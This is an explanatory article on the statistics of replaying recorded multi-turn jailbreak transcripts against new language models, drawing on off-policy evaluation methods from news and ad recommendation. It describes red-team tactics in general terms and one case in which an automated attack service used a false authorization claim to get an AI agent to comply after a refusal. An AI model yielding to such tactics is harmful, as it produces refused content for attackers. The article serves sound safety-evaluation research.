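# What replaying recorded adversarial conversations against new models can and cannot measure

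## What is replayed, and what is the replay meant to estimate?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. With large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, it mostly means writing messages that lead a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as weapon instructions or a phishing email. Practitioners call a successful attempt a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks take a single message, but many take a whole conversation in which the attacker reads each reply before deciding what to try next.

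Adversarial conversations take skilled labour to produce, so developers and outside evaluators keep the transcripts and run them again on new models. Replay takes little work and gives every new model the same messages. The source model is the one the attackers originally faced, and the target model is the new one. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each reply as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as producing the harmful result.

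Every attacker message after the first responds to something the source model wrote, and the target model might have written something else. Statisticians call the general problem off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one decision rule would perform from data gathered while another was in use. How much this problem matters for replay depends on what the evaluator wants to learn and what the transcripts contain.

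### How an attack becomes a transcript

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a public dataset from the company Scale AI, is a good example of recorded adversarial conversations. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues commissioned experienced red teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. The red teamers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test list, using an ordinary chat window with no view of the model's internals.

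For each request, one attacker had up to 30 minutes and then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second attacker started over without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked every claimed full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third attacker tried, and a second reviewer checked that result. OpenAI's GPT-4o then screened the successes that human reviewers had passed and accepted between 88% and 94% of them, depending on the defence. A request therefore counts as a success if at least one of up to three attackers broke the defence and both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted the result. By that definition, the attackers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against the strongest defence and 87.9% against the weakest.

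The team then stored only the successful attacks. The public files hold 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of multi-turn attacks, counts 406 distinct harmful aims among them and conversations as long as 34 turns. Each record also includes the attacker's main tactic, the time taken, the model's temperature (a setting that controls how random its replies are) and a note on the attacker's reasoning. With advice from lawyers, the team removed much of the material on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The four success rates imply about 685 successful attacks on the HarmBench requests, so the public set is considerably smaller than the number of attacks that succeeded. The team also deleted every model reply, so the public files contain only the attacker's side of each conversation.

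A stored conversation can also leave out dead ends, since it may be only the branch kept from a longer search. One of the defences turned to gibberish when it met a suspicious term and did not recover, and attackers told Li and colleagues that they had to restart or branch off from the last usable reply. In the same survey, attackers fitted their messages closely to the model they were attacking. One red teamer had relied on a tactic of inverted meanings against a defence called Cygnet, found it almost useless against another defence, and switched to a request about style.

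The outcome label is less reliable than the transcript's text. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical model outputs to eight automated judges. For 520 replies from Llama 3 8B Instruct under one automated attack, the judges' measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's was 5.0%. The judges with the lowest and highest rates also disagreed about whether that model or its predecessor was weaker.

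Song and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when they replayed the Scale AI conversations on five other models with two judges. On GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the attacks succeeded on the first try 40.2% of the time according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and 70.1% according to GPT-4o-mini. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 29.3% and 4.8%. When people labelled a sample of replies to MultiBreak's own attacks, they agreed with the GPT judge on 91% of the GPT-4.1-mini replies but only 13% of the DeepSeek ones, so the 4.8% probably reflects the judge more than the model.

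Keeping the judge constant from one model to the next does not cure this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected score as

measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)),

where the hit rate is the share of truly harmful replies that the judge catches. In their illustration two models both fail on exactly half of the attacks, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because its errors fall differently on the two models, one scores 60% and the other 46%. A replay that compares an old model with a new one is exposed to exactly this error, since new models often phrase their refusals and half-answers differently.

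### Three ways to run it again

Single-message replay is the simplest form. The evaluator sends one recorded attack message to the target model and judges the reply.

In user-script replay, the evaluator sends the recorded user messages in order, and the target model writes all its own replies. This is the multi-turn form that the public Scale AI files allow, because the source models' replies have been removed. Researchers outside security also use the technique. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics by changing one of a model's earlier replies and then sending the same later user messages. They state that their results do not account for how the user would have reacted to the changed reply.

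Last-reply replay keeps the recorded conversation, including the source model's earlier replies, and regenerates only the final reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale version at OpenAI. The researchers take everyday ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The procedure is the same for red-team conversations. They call the method a "single-turn approximation" and warn that it may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several turns.

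A live attack has no script. A person or program sees the target model's replies and adapts to them.

Dialogue researchers made a similar distinction well before anyone was replaying jailbreaks. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) separates static evaluation, in which people rate a system's reply, typically a single one, to a fixed context, from interactive evaluation, in which people talk to the system. Static evaluation takes less time and labour, but researchers expect it to be less reliable. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one reason, which is that success rates computed on a fixed set of dialogues don't account for mismatches in context. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an evaluation as static if the conversation histories are fixed in advance, and interactive if the next input depends on the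 model's latest reply.

By that test, last-reply replay is static and a live attack is interactive. User-script replay falls between them because the target model's replies accumulate in the history and can influence what it writes later, but they never change the next user message. For example, the recorded attacker may ask for more detail on a list that the target model declined to write.

A live attacker would notice the refusal and adapt to it. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of automated attack services run against working AI agents, describes one service that met a refusal, came back with a false claim of authorization, and got the agent to accept it. This single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show what a recorded script can lack, since the script contains a recovery from refusal only where the source model refused.

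### Four things the score might stand for

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that researchers often report one without defining what it estimates. A definition has to state what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue and in what proportions, and what the attackers know and may do. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate always depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, as well as the model. A success rate from a replay could estimate at least four different things.

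The failure rate on a fixed set of transcripts is the share on which the target model produces the harmful result when they are replayed in a particular way. Replay measures this rate directly, apart from judge error and the randomness of replies. This makes it a sound regression test, since it can reveal that an attack a developer had patched works again on the next model. The rate is not guaranteed to hold for attacks outside the set.

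A different quantity is the success rate that the same attackers would have had if they had attacked the target model directly, with the same skills, time limit and list of requests. They would have dropped tactics that failed and pursued openings that never appeared with the source model. People usually mean this rate when they say that a new model is "more robust to our red team" than the last, but it is counterfactual, and no transcript contains it.

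Measuring failure under the best available attacker means assuming no limits on skill or patience. Li, Han and colleagues note that real malicious users can spend more than 30 minutes, can bring in more people, and generally want a few harmful behaviours, not 240. Replay can give only a lower bound on the best attacker's success. If a recorded message or script works on the target model, a capable attacker could send it too, so the best attacker does at least as well on that request. Last-reply replay gives an even weaker bound because it puts another model's words in the target model's history, which some APIs allow but a normal chat window does not.

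The last candidate is how often the model fails in ordinary use, which depends mostly on what ordinary users do. If one kind of attack makes up one conversation in ten thousand and succeeds 40% of the time, it produces four failures per 100,000 conversations. Calculating that figure requires knowing how common the attack is as well as how often it succeeds. Red teams choose requests for severity and difficulty, which is reasonable for stress-testing but makes the set unrepresentative of ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues start from a uniform sample of real conversations for this reason.

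Each of these also has to specify a number of tries. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison that scored one output per request for one attack method and 392 for the other. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds about 98% of the time. In the reruns by Song and colleagues, using ten tries instead of one raised the success rate of the Scale AI conversations on GPT-4.1-mini from 40.2% to 55.7%, as judged by Llama Guard. Both figures are correct for their number of tries, but a one-try replay is not comparable with an original result that allowed three attackers half an hour each.

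### What the recording leaves out

The terms of off-policy evaluation help describe which parts of a live attack a replay preserves. A "policy" is any rule for choosing actions. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) treats a chatbot as the policy, its replies as the actions, and the human it talks to as the environment. On-policy evaluation scores conversations that people have with the chatbot being tested, while off-policy evaluation estimates the same score from conversations that people had with other chatbots.

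Let *x* be an attacker message, *y* a model reply, and *h* the history of the conversation up to and including the latest attacker message. The outcome *z* is 1 if the judge counts the result as harmful and 0 otherwise. *S*(*y* | *h*) is the probability that the source model writes reply *y* after history *h*, and *T*(*y* | *h*) is the same probability for the target model. *A*(*x* | *h*, *y*) is the probability that the attacker sends *x* after history *h* and reply *y*.

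Single-message replay takes *x* from the recordings, draws *y* from *T*, and judges *z*. The reply and the outcome both come from the target model. The evaluator can therefore observe the new outcome by running that model, whereas the analyst in the classic off-policy problem cannot go back and see what would have happened under a different action. However, the evaluator lacks the right mix of *x*. The recorded messages may over-represent one tactic or type of harm, or nobody may bother to send them to the new model.

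With two attacker messages there is a further gap:

- In a live attack, *x*₁ goes out, *T* produces *y*₁, the attacker chooses *x*₂ after reading *y*₁, and *T* produces *y*₂.
- In last-reply replay, *S* produced *y*₁, the attacker chose *x*₂ after reading it, and *T* produces only *y*₂.
- In user-script replay, *T* produces *y*₁ and *y*₂, but the attacker chose *x*₂ after reading a different *y*₁, from *S*.

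Neither replay contains the attacker's response to the target model's own first reply. Sometimes the recordings contain something close to it, because the source model once wrote a similar reply. Off-policy methods depend on this overlap, which is called coverage. Every situation the target model would meet must have some chance of appearing in the data. Jiang and colleagues observe that dialogue data can hardly meet this requirement because there are so many possible sentences. Importance weights, which weight each recorded reply by how likely it is under the target model relative to the source model, depend on the same overlap.

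### A two-turn example

For example, an attack might consist of an opening message and one more message. The source model engages with the opening 80% of the time and refuses otherwise, while the more cautious target model engages 20% of the time. The attacker then sends a follow-up, F, if the model engaged, or a rewording, R, if it refused. The judge evaluates only the final reply.

The target model's chance of giving a harmful final reply depends on the conversation before that reply. The table shows that chance for each situation and how often the situation arises under each procedure.

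| Before the final reply | Chance of harm | Live attack | Last-reply replay | User-script replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged, then F | 50% | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Refused, then R | 30% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Refused, then F | 5% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Engaged, then R | 40% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| **Overall harm rate** | | **34%** | **46%** | **17.6%** |

The live rate, which is the same-attackers quantity, is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34%. The replay estimates err in different directions.

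Last-reply replay gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%. Every conversation in it is coherent, because the attacker's second message answers the first reply in the record. But the proportions are wrong, because four-fifths of the histories contain an engaged first reply that the target model would seldom have written. The error is the gap in engagement rates multiplied by the gap in harm between the two coherent situations, or (0.8 − 0.2) × (50% − 30%) = 12 percentage points. The error can also be negative. If the 50% and the 30% were swapped, so that the attacker did better by rewording after a refusal, the live rate would be 46% and last-reply replay would give 34%.

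User-script replay measures the target model's engagement rate correctly, but the recorded follow-up often doesn't fit the target's reply. Of the recorded scripts, 80% contain F, the follow-up written for a cooperative model, and the target refuses the opening 80% of the time regardless of which follow-up comes next. So in 64% of runs F arrives after a refusal, where it works only 5% of the time. Another 4% of runs have the opposite mismatch. The matched runs contribute 8% and 4.8% to the overall success rate, and the mismatched runs contribute 3.2% and 1.6%, for a total of 17.6%, about half the live rate.

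This second error can occur even when the target model is no more cautious than the source model. Suppose the two were identical, engaging 80% of the time, with the harm rates in the table. A live attack would then succeed 46% of the time, and last-reply replay would correctly report 46%. User-script replay would report 40.4%, because the new first reply would sometimes differ from the recorded one. Replaying transcripts on their own source model is therefore an easy way to check how much using a fixed script lowers the measured success rate by itself.

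The 46% and 17.6% figures are both correct measurements of failure on the fixed set, but neither is the result of a new red-team exercise.

The arithmetic assumes that the target model treats the old replies as it would its own, which favours last-reply replay. The 50% in the table is the target model's harm rate after it has itself engaged, and the calculation applies the same 50% when the engaged reply came from the source model. A real model might react differently to a reply it would rarely have written. If the source model's engaged replies made the target model more likely to comply, so that F worked 60% of the time after them, last-reply replay would give a harm rate of 54%. If they made it less likely to comply, and F worked only 30% of the time, the replay would give 30%, which is below the live rate.

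## Why could recommender systems replay their logs without bias?

News websites faced a similar problem years before people began attacking chatbots. Suppose a site wants to test a new rule for choosing which article to show. Its log records only how each visitor responded to the one article the old rule chose. If the new rule would have chosen a different article, the site can't tell from its log whether the visitor would have clicked. Researchers at Yahoo! developed a method for replaying such logs and proved that its estimates are correct on average. The proof depends on conditions that a news site can arrange but that are mostly out of reach in a red-team exercise.

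*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studied the most prominent panel on the Yahoo! front page, which highlighted one article from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. The paper treated each visit as one round of a "contextual bandit" problem, in which the site receives some facts about the visitor, picks one of *K* articles, and records the payoff of that article alone, 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A live test would show how good a new policy for picking articles is, but it takes a lot of engineering and may annoy real readers. A simulator is safer, but any mistake in its model of readers carries over into the result.

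### Keep the matches and discard the rest

Yahoo! set aside a random slice of its traffic, and for those visits it ignored its usual rules and picked the article at random from the pool. To evaluate a new policy on this log, the researchers go through it one visit at a time:

1. Read the next logged visit, which consists of the visitor's features, the article on display and whether the visitor clicked.
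2. Give the new policy the features, together with the history of visits kept so far, and see which article it picks.
3. If it picks the article that the visitor actually saw, keep the visit. Add it to the history and count the click, if there was one.
4. If it picks anything else, discard the visit and leave the history as it was.
5. Stop after *n* kept visits and divide the number of clicks by *n*.

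Li and colleagues prove that any history of *n* kept visits is as likely under this procedure as it would be if the policy served *n* live visitors. The estimated click rate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. The theorem assumes that visits are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the logging rule chose uniformly at random, and that the set of *K* options stays fixed.

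For the proof, let *D*(*v*, *r*) be the probability that the next visitor has features *v* and would respond to the *K* articles with payoffs *r*, of which the log records only one. Given the history so far, the new policy picks an article for this visitor. The logging rule picked the same article with probability 1/*K*, regardless of who the visitor was or what they would have clicked on. So the probability that the next visit has features *v* and payoffs *r* and is kept is *D*(*v*, *r*) × 1/*K*. Dividing by the overall probability of being kept, 1/*K*, shows that kept visits have distribution *D*(*v*, *r*), the same as live visits. The kept visit is added to the history, and the same argument applies to the next step.

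The argument fails if the chance of a match depends on the visitor or the article, because then the 1/*K* no longer cancels. A logging rule that favoured sports stories would leave too many sports stories among the matches.

### The price in data

With *K* articles to choose from, the procedure needs *K* × *n* logged visits on average to keep *n*. With 20 articles, it keeps about 50,000 of a million visits. For an article policy with a true click rate of 5%, the standard error is then about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.02 if it kept all million. A site with Yahoo!'s traffic has enough visits to discard most of them and still get a precise estimate.

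Real logs are also finite, so the number of kept visits is random and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be strictly unbiased. A follow-up paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011), shows that this matters little for a fixed policy, because with high probability the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the log's length.

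If the logging rule favoured some options, the evaluator can correct the imbalance by also discarding some of the matches on those options. This technique, called rejection sampling, uses up more data than replaying a uniform log. *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2012) tested it on search-result pages where the system chose between a web link, news and a movie for the top slot. Rejection sampling kept about 900 of roughly 20,000 logged events, while the paper's own method kept about 13,000 by tolerating a little bias. The paper also shows how such bias can build up when the policy learns as it goes, because a distorted early step changes the history on which every later choice depends.

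### How well it matched live traffic

The follow-up study compared replay with live results. In November 2009, one slice of Yahoo!'s traffic saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate, updated every five minutes. The study replayed that sequence of articles on about 40 million visits from the random slice over the same ten days, with about 20 articles available at any time. The offline click rates were very close to the live ones, both for individual articles and for each day's total.

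The researchers first had to correct for repeat views. Live visitors who returned while an article was still the top choice saw it again, and people are less likely to click on something they have already passed over. Visitors in the random slice mostly saw a new article each time. The repeat views broke the assumption that visits are independent, so the researchers counted a user's consecutive views of one article as a single visit.

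Testing policies that learn from clicks was harder, because editors sometimes forced an article onto the page and the log didn't record when. So Li and colleagues calculated the ratio of offline to live click rate for each algorithm on each day. If replay works, the ratio can vary from day to day, but it should be the same for every algorithm on a given day. They compared the daily ratios of two algorithms by fitting a line, where a slope of 1 would mean the ratios matched. The slope was 1.019 over 16 days for a simple most-popular rule and a version that split users into 18 groups by age and gender. It was 1.113 over 18 days for the simple rule and a fully personalised algorithm. Li and colleagues attributed the discrepancies to the editorial rules and to engineering problems such as delayed model updates.

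This second test supports replay as a way to rank algorithms. It is weaker evidence about absolute click rates, since an error that inflated every algorithm's estimated rate equally would leave the slope at 1.

### Policies that learn

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but a single run can still be badly wrong. Li and colleagues give an extreme example with two articles, one that everybody clicks on and one that nobody does. The algorithm chooses one of them based on its first visitor, which amounts to a coin flip, and shows that article forever. Its expected click rate is 50%, but any single replay gives either 100% or 0%, however long the log is. Repeating the evaluation and averaging the results solves this problem. Estimates for the algorithms that Yahoo! tested varied much less. Over 100 random half-samples of a day's log, the standard deviation of the estimate was at most about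 2.4% of its mean.

Replay also leaves learning algorithms with less data. If it keeps one visit in *K*, an algorithm that would have learned from 20,000 visitors learns from only 20,000/*K*. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, call this time acceleration, because the world seems to change *K* times faster. It favours crude algorithms that learn quickly over better ones that learn slowly. A longer log doesn't help, because the news changes over that time and the algorithm has to start learning again. Nicol and colleagues suspect this is why a simple algorithm that ignored all information about the visitor won a public contest scored by replay on Yahoo! data.

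Their repair uses the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that treats a sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it:

- From a log of *L* events, draw *K* × *L* events at random, with replacement, so that each original event appears about *K* times.
- Run match-or-discard on this enlarged log, which leaves about *L* matches and gives the algorithm its full learning time.
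- Repeat many times and average. The spread between runs indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

Resampling presents the same visitor to the algorithm repeatedly, so the algorithm can memorise individuals. To counter this, the researchers add a little random noise to the visitor's features each time, which helped considerably on small logs. The method was more accurate than plain replay in simulations and on about 630 stretches of Yahoo! data, each with a stable pool of articles. However, the "true" click rate for the Yahoo! data was an average of replays on a larger sample, not a live measurement. The method also gives up strict unbiasedness, has to assume that nothing changes within each stretch, and can only repeat what is in the log.

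### When one choice leads to the next

On the news site, one visitor's click has no effect on who visits next. In a conversation, each reply shapes the next message, so the whole sequence of replies has to match. If each of three logged replies were picked uniformly at random from 20 options, only one sequence in 8,000 would match a given policy's choices, on average.

Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) developed replay methods for sequences of this kind in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. One method accepts or rejects entire episodes and makes no assumption about which parts of the past matter, so it is the closest match to a multi-turn chat. They tested it on an educational game about fractions, with 11 possible actions at each step and records of 11,550 players. With four steps per episode and a learning algorithm whose choices were partly random, the method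 evaluated an average of about 261 episodes before the data ran out. It did much worse on a standard test problem with 20 steps.

They also identify a bias that comes from running out of data. Suppose the logging rule took the first of two paths 99% of the time and the new algorithm takes each path half the time. Replays that take the rare path soon use up its records and stop. The replays that reach a later step have therefore mostly followed the common path, so the average at that step gives too much weight to results from that path. A modified version of the whole-episode method removes this bias, but it typically accepted very few episodes unless they were short.

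### Why the logging has to be random

Search advertising raises the same question in a more complicated form. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) wanted to predict how changes to Bing's advertising system would affect clicks and revenue. Live experiments typically took a couple of months each, so they tried to estimate the effects from existing logs.

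Ordinary logs can mislead because a hidden cause can affect both what the system shows and what users click. In one sample, users clicked on the second advertisement on a page 7.5% of the time when the system rated the top advertisement as attractive, and 6.2% of the time when it didn't. The relationship reversed when the pages were split by how attractive the system rated the second advertisement. With an attractive top advertisement, the click rate fell from 5.1% to 4.8% for weak second advertisements and from 18.1% to 15.6% for strong ones. The likely explanation is that people searching for something to buy click more on everything, and their searches also bring up stronger advertisements. Splitting the data corrects for this hidden cause, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

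Hidden causes probably affect red-team transcripts too. If attacks succeed more often after the source model engages with the opening message, that may be because engagement helps the attacker, or because the model engages more with requests that were already easier.

Random assignment removes the problem because a random number is unrelated to what the user wants. In its main experiment, the Bing team multiplied the minimum score an advertisement needs for a prominent position by a random factor, usually between about 0.5 and 1.75. It did this on 22 million result pages over five weeks. The team could then estimate the effect of a setting it had never deployed by giving more weight to pages whose factor would have been more likely under that setting. As a check, it ran a second slice of traffic with the minimum about 18% lower, and the predictions closely matched the measurements. The randomisation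 slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. The estimates became much less certain outside the range the random factors covered.

A log collected without any randomness may contain nothing to reweight. If a site always shows sport to one group of readers and finance to another, its log contains no evidence about how the second group responds to sport. *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman) shows that evaluation can be impossible when the logging rule bases its choices on information about the user. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) relaxes the requirement for deliberate randomisation and uses historical logs collected without it. Such methods estimate the missing probabilities, so the accuracy of their results depends on those estimates.

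*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* also explains that plain replay, with no matching or weighting, is enough when the evaluator can recompute every step between the change and the measurement. Bottou and colleagues give the example of an image classifier. An evaluator can find out how a new classifier would have done on old images by running it on them and counting the errors. Single-message replay meets this condition for a given set of messages, but multi-turn replay does not, because the evaluator can't rerun the attacker.

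### From articles to chat replies

Match-or-discard can be applied to the two-turn example from the previous section by treating the first reply as a choice between engaging and refusing. The evaluator sends the opening message to the target model and keeps the transcript only if the target makes the same choice as the source model. In 16% of cases both models engage, and in another 16% both refuse. With the harm rates from the table, attacks succeed in 40% of these matches, compared with 34% in live testing.

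The remaining error comes from the logs, in which the source model engaged four times as often as it refused. If it had engaged half the time, engaged matches would have made up 10% of the transcripts and refused matches 40%, and the rate among all matches would have been 34%. The evaluator can get the same rate from the actual transcripts by keeping only one in four of the engaged matches, which offsets the imbalance. The matches that remain are a fifth of the transcripts (4% engaged and 16% refused).

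User-script replay keeps the mismatched runs that this filter would discard, which is why its estimate in the example was so low. Last-reply replay never generates a first reply from the target model, so it cannot detect a mismatch.

Discarding mismatches is hard with real chat replies because there are far more than two possible replies. Even if a 50-word reply had only two acceptable choices at each word, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible replies, and two models would almost never produce the same one. The main exceptions are probably short stock refusals, so requiring exact matches would mostly keep conversations that began with one. Sorting replies into broad categories, as in the example, produces more matches but assumes that the attacker would respond the same way to every reply in a category. That assumption fails when an attacker picks up on a particular detail in a half-answer.

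Attackers also differ from independent visitors to a front page because they reuse what worked in earlier conversations and swap tactics with colleagues, so 50 transcripts from one team contain less information than 50 from unconnected strangers. Yahoo! could largely fix its problem with returning readers by changing how it counted views, but there is no equally simple way to remove the effect of what an attacker has learned. Attackers also react to the new model. The Bing estimates explicitly exclude how users and advertisers would respond to a change over time, and Bottou and colleagues advise tracking extra measures, such as human ratings of the advertisements' relevance, to check whether that omission causes harm. With a newly released chat model, attackers can start reacting in the first conversation, as soon as they see an old tactic fail.

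## Can importance weighting correct for the new model's different replies?

Match-or-discard replay discards most of a log. Importance weighting keeps every transcript and weights it by how likely its replies are under the target model relative to the source model. On average, the weighted result equals the success rate of a live attack on the target model, provided that attackers treat both models alike and the source model could have produced any reply the target model might give (coverage). Even then, a log rarely has enough transcripts to make the result precise.

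### Where the weight comes from

Take a conversation of *k* attacker messages and *k* replies, in the notation of the first section. The probability that this exact conversation occurs with the source model is a product of alternating attacker and model terms:

*A*(*x*₁) × *S*(*y*₁ | *h*₁) × *A*(*x*₂ | *h*₁, *y*₁) × *S*(*y*₂ | *h*₂) × … × *S*(*y*ₖ | *h*ₖ)

In a live attack on the target model, each *S* becomes a *T* and each *A* stays as it is. Dividing the new product by the old one cancels every attacker term and leaves the importance weight:

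*w* = [*T*(*y*₁ | *h*₁) / *S*(*y*₁ | *h*₁)] × … × [*T*(*y*ₖ | *h*ₖ) / *S*(*y*ₖ | *h*ₖ)]

The evaluator multiplies each outcome *z* by its weight and averages the results. If a conversation has probability *p* with the source model and *q* with the target model, it contributes *p* × (*q*/*p*) × *z* to this average. That equals *q* × *z*, its contribution to the live success rate. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied this classical statistical technique to reinforcement learning. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for language-model agents, with a website or text game in place of the attacker.

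A shopping site returns the same page to any model that clicks a given link, so its terms cancel exactly. The terms for human attackers can cancel even if the attackers differ in skill, as long as the same mix of people attacks the same requests. But they don't cancel if the attackers know which model is answering and plan accordingly, or if they have learned from earlier conversations. Restarts are also a problem when an attacker regenerates a reply until a useful one appears and the record keeps only that one, because *S*(*y* | *h*) then understates how often such replies enter the recordings.

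In last-reply replay, the target model writes the final reply, so only the *k* − 1 earlier replies need a ratio. Single-message replay has no earlier replies, so every weight is 1.

In user-script replay, the target model writes every reply, so the model terms are already right, but the attacker terms no longer cancel. In the two-turn example, weighting for the attacker would fix this. A live attacker would always send the follow-up F after the model engages, but F makes up only 80% of the scripts, so it gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 in those runs. The rewording R gets 1/0.2 = 5 after a refusal, and runs where the scripted message doesn't match the model's reply get 0. The estimate is then 0.16 × 1.25 × 50% + 0.16 × 5 × 30% = 34%, which is the live rate. But nobody can calculate the probability that a human attacker would type a particular sentence, so the rest of this section deals with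 last-reply replay.

### How quickly the data run out

In the two-turn example, the source model engages 80% of the time and the target model 20%, so a transcript with an engaged first reply gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and one with a refusal gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted success rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 50% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 34%, compared with 46% from unweighted last-reply replay.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a fifth of the transcripts now carry four-fifths of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Since the weights average 1, this is about the number of transcripts divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so 1,000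 transcripts have an effective sample size of about 308.

That is a rule of thumb that works best when weights and outcomes are nearly unrelated. The exact standard error in this example is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 live attacks, so the transcripts give an estimate about as precise as 258 live attacks would. Match-or-discard replay would have kept 200 transcripts.

With more than one earlier reply, the weights multiply. If each reply differs between the models as much as the first one does here, and the differences are independent, the mean squared weights multiply as well:

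| Earlier replies to correct | Mean squared weight | What 1,000 transcripts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 308 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 95 |
| 4 | 112 | 9 |
| 10 | about 131,000 | less than 1 |

The public Scale AI conversations average a little over five prompts, which would leave about four replies to correct.

The table is optimistic because it treats a reply as a choice between engaging and refusing. The exact weight uses the probability of the full text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Suppose the source model gives two possible tokens a probability of 50% each, and the target model gives them 61% and 39%. The mean squared ratio for that token is about 1.05. Over 300 such tokens, a reply of a few paragraphs, it grows to 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million.

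*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) shows that the logarithm of an importance weight, which is a sum over tokens, approaches a bell curve as replies get longer. Under that approximation, if the mean squared weight were 2.3 million, half of all transcripts would have a weight below 0.0007, and about one transcript in 15,000, each with a weight above 1,500, would account for half of the total weight.

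An archive of a few thousand conversations would probably contain none of those. Its weighted success rate would usually be well below the true one, and nearly always close to zero if there were four such replies to correct. So when plain importance weighting fails, it tends to make a vulnerable model look safe.

Weights can degenerate even between two versions of one model. Huang and colleagues studied a form of training in which an outdated copy of a model generates text and the current copy learns from it. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, with the outdated copy ten training steps behind, the effective sample size declined and then collapsed. Accuracy on mathematics problems also fell sharply, although the researchers had capped the weights at 8. They also note that differences in numerical precision, hardware or software can create a mismatch by themselves. An evaluator who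 recomputes the source model's probabilities on a different system may therefore get weights other than 1 for an identical model.

### Estimators with smaller weights

Statisticians have several ways to reduce exploding weights. Per-decision weighting, from Precup and colleagues, weights the result at each step only by the ratios up to that step, because later choices cannot affect it. The estimate remains unbiased, given coverage.

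Per-decision weighting helps when a judge scores every turn. An evaluator can then group successful attacks by the turn of the first harmful reply, and the weight for an early success includes only a few ratios. If an attack succeeds only on the last turn, the weight includes every ratio and is the same as the full weight.

Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights rather than by the number of transcripts, as the plain version does, so the estimate always lies between 0% and 100%. A huge weight distorts the estimate less because it also appears in the denominator. The estimate is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the number of transcripts grows. In the two-turn example, the standard error falls from 2.9 points to 2.6. With long replies, however, one transcript may carry nearly all the weight, and the estimated success rate is then close to 0% or 100%, depending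 on whether that attack succeeded.

A further method, doubly robust estimation, adds a prediction. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied it to one-step choices of the kind a news site makes. The evaluator builds a model that predicts the outcome in each situation, uses it to predict the target model's overall rate, and then corrects that figure with the weighted prediction errors from the log:

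estimate = predicted rate + average of [*w* × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)]

Suppose the predictor expects harm 45% of the time after engagement and 20% after a refusal, when the true figures are 50% and 30%. Its predicted rate for the target model is 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 20% = 25%. The weighted errors add 0.8 × 0.25 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 × 10 = 9 points, which gives the correct 34%. If the predictor had been right, its errors would have averaged zero, and even wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. So the estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right.

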